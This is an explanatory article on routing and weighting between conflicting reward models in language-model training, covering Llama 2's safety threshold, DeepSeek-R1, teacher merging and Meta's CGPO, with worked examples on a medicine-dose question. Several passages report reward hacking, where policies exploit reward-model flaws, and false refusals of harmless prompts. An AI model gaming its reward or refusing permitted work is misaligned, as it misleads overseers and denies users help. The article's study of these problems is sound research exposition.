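# Routing between reward models when their preferences conflict

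## Why reward models disagree and what it takes to choose between them

In one of the last stages of training, a language model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can grade arithmetic or code, but for most other requests the grader is a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It is used in place of human judgments, which would cost too much to collect for every response. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

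Developers often train one policy against several reward models, each fitted to its own domain. A domain can be a class of prompts, such as mathematics, or a criterion, such as helpfulness or safety. Two reward models sometimes rank the same pair of responses in opposite order. Developers can resolve the conflict with a rule in the code, a classifier, a learned weighting, an algorithm that tries out reward models and keeps the ones that work, or a vote.

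### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so the raw material is comparisons: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard way of fitting that number from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

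P(first beats second) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the first response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the data.

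The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so if one reward model gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2, that alone doesn't mean they disagree. They disagree when they rank responses differently or the gaps between their scores differ.

The policy then trains on the scores, usually to maximize the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is normally the policy as it was before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from the reference model's, and a larger β penalizes that movement more. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

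Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any given reward, the objective above has a known best policy: take the reference model, multiply each response's probability by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward of a response in terms of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which acts on the policy directly:

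loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) )

π is the probability that the policy gives a response and π₀ the probability that the reference model gives it. Training raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO learns from ordered pairs, so any disagreement between reward models has to end before a pair reaches the loss. By then somebody or something has marked one response as chosen.

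### Why developers use more than one

One reason is that reward models are unevenly accurate. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, built the first widely used test of this, RewardBench. Each item has a prompt and two responses, one of them verified as better, often for a concrete reason such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The reward model passes if it scores the verified response higher, so guessing gets 50%. The items cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder: 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly unpublished questions from real users, with one right answer among four in most domains and a guessing rate of 25%. Three of the top scorers in their 2025 results had quite different profiles (figures in percent):

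| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen, 72B) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

The simplest argument for routing is that taking the best of the three models in each column would give an average of 88.1, four points above the best single model. Some of the unevenness comes from training data. In Malik and colleagues' own training runs, one preference dataset helped with safety and staying on topic, while another helped with factuality.

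It is less clear whether those four points would carry over to a trained policy. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted results well (a correlation of 0.87) when a system only picks the best of several finished responses. In reinforcement learning, results leveled off once reward models were reasonably good, and they dropped when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between scores on the first RewardBench and performance after training. A router that always picks the benchmark leader could easily choose a poor reward model for training.

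The second reason is that a policy trained against one reward model learns to exploit its flaws. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from the reference model. When log M is the smaller term, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

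Combining several reward models is easier than choosing between them, because a quirk of one need not decide the outcome. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even the more varied members shared some error patterns. When all the models make the same error, a router can't help either, because every model it could choose is wrong.

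The third reason is that the criteria conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets collected at the AI company Anthropic. In one, workers chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful response. A reward model fitted mainly to one quality did "much worse than chance" on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50% on the harm comparisons. A score well below that means the model ranked most pairs backwards, so the features that raised a response's score on one criterion tended to lower it on the other.

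Bai and colleagues also found that a single reward model could learn from both datasets mixed together, so separate reward models aren't the only option. Larger models did better on both datasets and depended less on the proportions of the mix. But mixing hides the conflict, whereas a developer with two separate scores can at least see that they disagree. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined reward models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and found neurons that promote one behavior while often suppressing the other. A substantial fraction of neurons served both objectives, and these had an outsized influence on the result.

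### Accuracy gaps and value conflicts

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24. One response gives the correct answer, 408, and the other sets out its steps clearly but arrives at 398. A reward model trained for chat scores the second response higher, while one trained for mathematics scores the first higher. Both models should reward correct arithmetic, so the chat model is wrong. A disagreement like this, in which one model is wrong by a standard that applies to both, is an accuracy gap.

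*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example of the other kind of disagreement, a value conflict, in which each reward model ranks the responses correctly by its own criterion but the criteria favor different responses. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One response is more complete and better organized, so it ranks higher on helpfulness, while the other ranks higher on harmlessness. Putting harmlessness first is a decision about priorities, even though few people would hesitate to make it here.

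One way to tell an accuracy gap from a value conflict is to imagine that each reward model perfectly measured what it was designed to measure. Only a value conflict would still make them disagree.

An accuracy gap has a right answer, so a developer can collect labeled examples, train the router to predict which reward model gets each one right, and test it on new examples. In a value conflict, someone has to rank the criteria before the examples can be labeled, so a router trained on those labels learns that person's ranking, or the average ranking if several people did the labeling.

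Benchmarks like RewardBench measure the first ability, because each item has a label that defines the right answer. In the safety section of the first RewardBench, UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher on only 18% of prompts asking for dangerous content, but it was right on 95% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with 93% on the dangerous prompts and 42% on the harmless ones. The labels turn this apparent clash of values into two kinds of error, so a router that sent each prompt to the right model would beat both. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues were deliberately conservative with safety questions on which users might disagree about what a model should do. That is sensible in a test of accuracy, but it makes a high score weak evidence about how a system handles value conflicts.

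In real data, reward models sometimes disagree over responses that are equally good. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the best scores on the two RewardBenches at 94% and 84%, but object that such tests mostly assume one response is always better. One of their prompts asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below a player who had won nothing there that year. The two winners tie by any shared standard, so this is an accuracy problem, but a test with a single correct answer would miss it.

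People also disagree among themselves. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts, and less came from annotator error. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated ratings of the same item often fall into clusters or opposing camps. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this split. It fits the same score gap to a 60% preference whether everyone leans slightly one way or six people in ten feel strongly and the other four feel strongly the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response nearly as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A single reward model can therefore contain a value conflict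 that its developer has settled by majority, probably without noticing.

### A question about a medicine

Reasonable people hesitate over how to answer a user who asks about exceeding the stated dose of a medicine. Response A answers fully, while Response B is cautious and refers the user to a pharmacist. The scores below are invented, and each reward model is right by its own criterion.

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
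|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

One way to decide is to take a weighted sum of the scores. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, response A gets 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w, and response B gets 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.4w. A wins only if w is above 0.6. For example, B wins by 0.70 to 0.60 at equal weights, while A wins by 0.72 to 0.62 at w = 0.7. The threshold would change if one model's scores were on a wider scale.

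The four scores don't determine w, the weight that sets how much one criterion counts against another. A reference tool for nurses and a chatbot popular with teenagers might reasonably use different weights.

A router picks one reward model, or one trained expert, for a given input. If it picks the helpfulness model here, A wins, and if it picks the safety model, B wins. This is equivalent to setting w to 1 or 0, even if nobody specified a weight. A router that learned from accuracy gaps may handle those very well, but it will also pick a model for value conflicts like the medicine question, and so set a priority that no one chose. This is the main worry about learned routers, and how far it applies depends on what each one learned from.

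A gate is a softer method that weights several reward scores or experts according to the input. In the example, A's lead is w − 0.6, so a gate that outputs w = 0.61 gives A a lead of only 0.01, which is a very weak training signal in reinforcement learning. But if the developer uses the combined score to label a pair for DPO, A becomes the chosen response at 0.61 and the rejected one at 0.59.

Specialists can be built as a mixture of experts or as adapters. A mixture of experts is a network made of several sub-networks, the experts, with a gate that selects which of them run on an input or sets how much each one counts. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models built this way, including one that weights its experts by the meaning of the prompt, and notes that the extra components generally make them slower to run. An adapter is a small set of added weights that specializes a shared model, so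 a developer can keep one for each domain and swap or mix them.

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which improving one criterion means worsening another. A and B are both on it because switching from either to the other raises one score and lowers the other. A third response, C, explains the risks and warning signs of an overdose, leaves out anything that would help someone take a dangerous amount, and scores 0.8 on both criteria. C is also on the front, and it wins for every w between 0.25 and about 0.83. Much of the original dilemma therefore came from having only two responses to choose from, although outside that range the weight still determines whether A or B wins.

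## Fixed rules in released models: Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1

A developer can settle cases like the medicine question in advance by writing a rule into the training code. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of language models released in July 2023. The models are long out of date, but Meta published the full rule, including its threshold, so readers can work out exactly what it does.

### Llama 2's two reward models

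Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety in *Llama 2*. Bai and colleagues had found that the two sometimes trade off. Touvron and colleagues argued that a single model would have difficulty judging both, because it would have to pick the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones.

Meta collected more than a million comparisons to train Llama 2's reward models. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, following either helpfulness or safety guidelines. For safety, they focused on adversarial prompts and also marked which responses were safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of these pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, the annotator preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator preferred the unsafe response to a safe one, because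 it believed people would also like the safer response better. Some of the excluded pairs may have been mistakes, but others may have been value conflicts. By excluding them, Meta settled any such conflicts in favor of safety before it trained a reward model.

The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mix. The helpfulness comparisons helped most on pairs where both responses were safe.

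Both models used the Bradley-Terry loss with one addition, a margin m:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

The margin is larger when annotators called the chosen response significantly better, so training pushes the two scores further apart for strong preferences. On Meta's test sets, the models picked the response that annotators preferred this often (in percent, with guessing at 50):

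| | Safety pairs, all | Safety pairs, "significantly better" | Helpfulness pairs, all | Helpfulness pairs, "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness model | 62.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 80.7 |

The safety model predicted helpfulness preferences poorly, but the helpfulness model's accuracy on safety pairs was within two points of the safety model's. A separate safety model therefore added little accuracy, but it gave Meta the separate safety score that the combining rule requires.

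### The rule and its threshold

The rule chooses one of the two scores, each between 0 and 1, for every response:

- reward = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
- reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw unsafe responses. The threshold is meant to catch unsafe responses to the other prompts. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses (a recall of 0.55). If it misses an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, that response receives its full helpfulness score.

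These figures come from safety prompts, but the threshold only matters for untagged ones, and the 0.89 precision can't be assumed to hold there. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same share, the precision and recall imply that roughly 5% of safe responses also scored below 0.15. If the error rates were the same on ordinary prompts but only 1% of responses were unsafe, fewer than one in ten responses below the threshold would be unsafe. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because the safety model is likely to raise fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts than on adversarial ones.

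Meta then rescaled the chosen score s in two steps. It first applied the logit function, log(s / (1 − s)), which undoes the logistic function and turns a score between 0 and 1 back into an unbounded number. It then whitened the result, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, to stabilize training and keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

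### The medicine question under Meta's rule

The table applies the rule to the three responses from the earlier example and to two new ones. Response D urges the user to take more, and Response E is harmless but off topic. All the scores are invented, and the rewards are shown before rescaling.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward with tag | Reward without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
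| B: cautious, suggests a pharmacist | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C: explains risks and warning signs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D: urges the user on | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E: off the topic | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

B ranks first, with A well behind, when the prompt is tagged, but A ranks first when it isn't. The person or program that tags the prompt therefore decides which response ranks first, regardless of the responses themselves.

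C never comes first, although it was the best of the three for every helpfulness weight from 0.25 to about 0.83, because above the threshold the rule only allows weights of 0 and 1. C still earns a good reward with or without the tag, but the policy can always earn more by moving to the extreme that the weight favors. On tagged prompts C also does no better than E, since helpfulness no longer counts. The 10% of helpfulness data in the training mix for Meta's safety model probably reduced this effect by teaching the model to prefer the better of two safe responses.

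The threshold affects only D. Without the tag, the safety model sets D's reward and the helpfulness model sets the other responses' rewards. D's reward is far below those of A, B and C, as intended. But D gets 0.1 and E gets 0.05, so the policy would learn to prefer dangerous advice to a useless but harmless reply.

That result is close to arbitrary. After the logit step, D has −2.20 and E has −2.94. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores constant shifts, so the helpfulness model could equally well have scored everything one point higher, which would give E −1.94 and put it above D. Whitening doesn't fix this, because Meta applied it after choosing between the safety and helpfulness scores, so both kinds of score are shifted and divided by the same amounts. Touvron and colleagues found that their reward models' scores tracked human ratings of single responses well. This is some evidence that a score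 of 0.1 is meaningful by itself, but it doesn't show that 0.1 for safety is as bad as 0.1 for helpfulness.

In practice, the comparison is less direct than it appears in the table. Meta trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that takes one response per prompt and compares its reward with a running estimate of the expected reward. Rewards from both models contribute to that estimate.

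The threshold also creates a sudden drop in the reward. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. On untagged prompts, raising the safety score further above 0.15 does not increase the reward.

### DeepSeek-R1 sorts prompts instead of responses

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a rule without a threshold for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes choosing the grader by the type of prompt. For mathematics, coding and logic, a program checks whether the answer is correct and whether the output has the required format, and the two rewards count equally. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these prompts because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

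Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model scores the responses. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomized, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses to keep the reward model from learning to prefer long ones. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Because the safety model learned to classify single responses rather than compare them, its training did little to make it score a useful safe answer above an empty one.

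The two reward models also score different parts of the output. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to reward usefulness without interfering with the reasoning. The safety model scores everything, including the reasoning. On a prompt from the safety dataset, a dangerous detail in the reasoning can therefore lower the policy's reward even if the final answer is careful. Neither model checks the reasoning for harm on a helpfulness prompt.

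DeepSeek trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt (16 in this case) and computes how far each one stands above or below the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The same grader scores every response in a group, so the confusion between D and E can't occur. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes most of the scale problem. For example, if a reward model's scores all doubled, the advantages would stay the same.

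The drawback of DeepSeek's rule is that it has no safety check on helpfulness prompts. If the medicine question were in the helpfulness dataset, D would earn 0.7 and beat the cautious B, which has 0.5. Under Meta's threshold, D would have earned only 0.1. DeepSeek's rule gives a cleaner comparison between responses, but it depends entirely on each prompt being in the right dataset.

*DeepSeek-R1* openly reports one measured tradeoff. The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's tests, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

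DeepSeek also limited the influence of the helpfulness and safety reward models by using them for only part of the final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that training with these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Specialist teachers in 2026

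By 2026 several developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had moved the choice to a later stage. They train specialist versions of a model, each against the graders for its own domain, then merge them into one. *Motif 3* (2026) gives practical reasons for not training one policy against every grader at once: graders differ in speed and in how much their rewards vary, and mixing unrelated rewards links failures that would otherwise be separate.

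The usual way to merge specialist models is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, a specialist acting as teacher gives its own probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Conflicts are then between teachers instead of reward models, and a rule has to pick the teacher.

In most of these models, the prompt's domain determines which reward is used. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, treats safety as one domain alongside mathematics, coding, search and others. Programs and a language-model judge check tasks with known answers, while a judge with detailed rubrics scores helpfulness and safety. Xiaomi says it wanted to avoid a "see-saw", in which improving one skill worsens another. The merged model matched or beat the best specialist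 teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, but it scored 86.2 on creative writing against the teacher's 90.1, and 45.4 on web browsing against 51.7. None of the benchmarks measures safety, so they can't show whether the merge shifted the balance between safety and helpfulness.

Upstage, a Korean company, divided values more finely. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve teachers, four of which cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer). Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher, which provides the student's only reward for that prompt. The medicine question could plausibly go to three of those four. Neither Xiaomi's nor Upstage's account of the merge includes a rule for prompts that fit several domains, so whoever sorts the prompts settles such conflicts, perhaps without recognizing them.

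Other developers attach a weight to each teacher. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model, uses a factor λ for each domain to control how often its prompts appear or how much they count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten teachers with weights "typically determined by the relative importance of the expert". Both use explicit tradeoff weights, but the phrase "relative importance" doesn't specify who judged it or by what standard.

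Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, point out that routing determines which teacher gives feedback but not how strongly that feedback changes the student. When they merged specialists in Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, the student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Rescaling each domain's feedback by its measured spread recovered most of that advantage, mainly by reducing the feedback on instruction following, which had been crowding out mathematics even though no one had set weights to favor it. Fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well, so a developer could have made the correction with a few constants.

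Picking one teacher also leaves the others with no influence on the response, even if it is bad by their standards. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) proposes letting the other teachers assess the same text. Their agreement with the chosen teacher guides how much credit each token gets, and their feedback limits updates that would damage their own domains.

### Beam's ranked principles

The AI company Reflection was more explicit about conflicts when it released Beam in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that safety can conflict with following instructions and that trying to be helpful can make a response less accurate. It ranks the principles in three tiers. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, without exception. Accuracy and instruction following come next, and helpfulness comes last, as a default.

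For safety training, Reflection turned the ranking into a pass/fail rule. If a request is labeled harmless, the response passes by answering and fails by refusing or redirecting. If it is labeled harmful, the reverse holds, so the label plays the same role as Meta's tag. If someone had labeled the medicine question harmless, A would pass and B would probably fail. Labeling it harmful would reverse those results. C is harder to place, because a judge could reasonably call it either an answer or a redirection.

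Reflection used a more finely adjustable rule for accuracy. On factual questions, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, declining to answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 0.5. A developer who cared more about avoiding errors could raise the reward for declining to 0.8, and answering would then be better only when p is above 0.8.

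Reflection trained two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for alignment. Some families of tasks always use the same teacher. For the others, each response is randomly assigned a teacher, with probability r of getting the agentic one. Over many responses, r acts as a tradeoff weight between the two teachers. Suppose the agentic teacher would begin a refusal 20% of the time and the alignment teacher 80% of the time. The student that minimizes the average loss refuses 50% of the time if r is 0.5, and about 30% if r is 0.8.

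Reflection's measurements show how much such settings can matter. During the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The merge then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. The ranking of principles was the same throughout, so the balance presumably depended on other choices, such as using five harmful prompts for every harmless one in safety training and giving safety tasks 5% of the alignment teacher's training mix. Someone who wanted a different balance would learn more from those settings than from the three tiers. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

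### Reading, disputing and changing a rule

A written rule is much easier to debate than an unwritten one. Anyone who reads Meta's paper can object that a backstop with a recall of 0.55 misses too much. Given the scores, they can also work out what a different threshold would do without running an experiment. At 0.35, for example, response A would fall below the threshold on an untagged prompt. A's reward would drop from 0.9 to 0.3, and C would come first with 0.8.

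The choice of 0.15 is also a value judgment, though reporting its precision and recall can hide this. A higher threshold catches more unsafe responses but penalizes more safe ones. Both effects can be measured, but the measurements don't determine how many needless penalties are worth one extra catch, and Touvron and colleagues don't explain the balance they chose. It's odd for a few engineers to decide this for millions of users, although publishing the threshold at least makes their decision visible.

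The rule also depends on labels that are much harder to inspect. In one of Meta's examples of safety training data, a user asks the model for a brutal roast with swearing, and the sample answer is a refusal that suggests constructive feedback instead. Many people would call that request harmless fun, but if prompts like it carry the safety tag, helpfulness doesn't count toward their reward at all. More categories can make the boundary less crude, and Meta later sorted prompts into several tasks with separate judges, but each new category needs its own boundary.

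A threshold or weight that suits an early version of a model may also be wrong for a later one, even if no one has changed their mind about safety. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model quickly loses accuracy as the policy's responses change, which is why they collected new comparisons every week. Reflection found that its raters' standards shifted as well. When judging early versions of Beam, they cared most about how fully a response covered the request, but with later versions they cared less about this and more about whether the response stayed focused.

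Finally, these rules are easier for outsiders to criticize than to change. Meta released Llama 2's base and chat models, but not the two reward models or the tagged prompts. A developer who disagreed with the 0.15 threshold could train the chat model further, but couldn't rerun Meta's training with a different one.

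## Sorting prompts by task: Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization

Llama 2's safety tag sorted prompts into two groups. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, October 2024) introduced Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which sorts prompts into as many groups as the developer likes and gives each group its own reward model and pass/fail checks.

Xu and colleagues object to the usual approach of combining reward models with the same weights for every prompt. They give the example of weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10%, which may work for ordinary prompts but lead to risky responses to dangerous ones. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb. If a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1, the combined score is 0.81 for the answer and 0.19 for the refusal. Giving harmlessness more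 weight fixes this, but the extra weight also applies to harmless requests, such as those for recipes. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single set of weights inevitably reduces the gains on both criteria, because it sacrifices some progress on each task for the other.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because if the safety model gave all harmless recipes the same score, it wouldn't affect which one wins, and equal weights would get both kinds of prompt right. But real reward models rarely score so evenly. Xu and colleagues trained their safety model on potentially harmful prompts, so its scores for recipes could favor almost anything, and a mixed reward would pass those preferences on to the policy.

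### How CGPO trains a policy

1. Before training, the developer sorts the prompts into tasks that don't overlap. The sorting can follow the source of the data, or a language model can do it from written definitions of the tasks.
2. The policy writes one or more responses to a batch of prompts from each task, and that task's judges check them. A judge is a program or a language model that returns pass or fail. A response that fails any judge counts as negative, however high its reward.
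3. The task's reward model scores the responses, and the task's optimizer turns scores and verdicts into a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters.
4. The training code multiplies each task's gradient g by a preset weight ρ, adds the results and updates the policy:

change in parameters ∝ ρ₁g₁ + ρ₂g₂ + … + ρₗgₗ

Each task also has its own limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Mathematics and coding get more responses per prompt and a looser limit than general chat, because their judges are precise.

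Xu and colleagues tried three optimizers. The first, CRPG, compares each response with a baseline response to the same prompt:

calibrated reward = σ( r(response) − r(baseline) )

This estimates the chance that the response beats the baseline and removes the arbitrary offset that made Llama 2's two reward models hard to compare. A response that fails a judge gets a reward of zero. CRPG then subtracts the batch's average reward, so training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

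The second optimizer, CODPO, runs DPO on the highest-scoring response that passed and the lowest-scoring one that failed. The third, CRRAFT, discards the failures and trains the policy to imitate the best response that remains.

### Meta's experiment

Xu and colleagues started from Llama 3.0 70B and defined five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement, and harmful intent. One helpfulness model covered the first three. An engagement model predicted whether users would like a response, and a safety model covered harmful intent.

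The judges compensate for known weaknesses of these reward models. Some are programs that compare mathematical answers with reference answers, run code against tests and check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as the number of paragraphs. Others are language models that check for refusals, contradictions of verified facts and unsafe content. For unsafe content, Meta used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier it had already released.

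The table compares the three versions of CGPO with PPO, the algorithm Meta used for Llama 2 (all figures in percent):

| | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Difficult user requests (Arena-Hard) | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| Coding, no examples given (HumanEval) | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
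| Coding, four examples given (HumanEval) | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

CRPG and CRRAFT beat PPO on most capability tests, but CODPO did worse than PPO on both chat tests. No version beat PPO on predicted engagement. The paper's abstract reports a 7.4% gain on AlpacaEval 2, while its results show gains of 1.1 points for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT.

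After its collapse in coding, the PPO model still solved 66% of the problems when it saw four examples first. It could evidently still write code and had probably stopped presenting it in a form the test could run. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from CRPG, its coding scores without examples fell similarly after 180 steps. So the judges, rather than the separate reward models, prevented the collapse. It's harder to say what produced the chat gains, since CGPO changed the judges, the optimizer and the treatment of tasks at once.

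The last two rows matter most for value conflicts. The violation test uses adversarial prompts, and the refusal test uses innocent ones that sound alarming, such as "How to kill the lights". CRRAFT has slightly fewer violations than PPO and the same rate of false refusals. None of the three versions beats another on both measures, so all three are on the Pareto front between violations and refusals.

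Choosing among CRPG, CRRAFT and CODPO requires deciding how much worse a safety violation is than a false refusal. Suppose prompts that risk a violation and prompts that risk a false refusal were equally common, and a developer thought one violation was as bad as k false refusals. CRPG would be the best choice for k below about 2.7, CRRAFT for k between 2.7 and 12, and CODPO for k above 12. The three versions had the same tasks, reward models and judges, so the choice of optimizer, which looks purely technical, substantially changed the balance between safety and helpfulness.

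### What happens to an ambiguous prompt

CGPO has no setting for weighing safety against helpfulness on a given prompt, so the balance depends largely on whether the prompt is sorted into "general chat" or "harmful intent". For example, the false refusal judge takes only the response as input, so it can detect a refusal but not whether the prompt warranted one. A refusal in general chat counts as false because someone decided that the prompt belonged in that category.

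The medicine question could reasonably be sorted as general chat or as harmful intent. Xu and colleagues describe refusal and factuality judges for general chat, and a safety judge for harmful intent. Suppose the refusal judge flags the cautious response B because it sends the user to a pharmacist, and the safety judge flags only D, which urges the user to take more. In the table, the invented scores from earlier serve as calibrated rewards, and the four responses make up a complete batch. A positive number means CRPG makes the response more likely.

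| Response | Reward in general chat | Minus average | Reward in harmful intent | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B: cautious, suggests a pharmacist | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| C: explains risks and warning signs | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| D: urges the user on | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Moving the prompt from one task to the other reverses the training signal for A, B and D, and only C does well in both. In general chat, the policy learns to give the dangerous response slightly more often, because neither of that task's judges checks for danger. Llama 2's threshold would have flagged D even on an untagged prompt.

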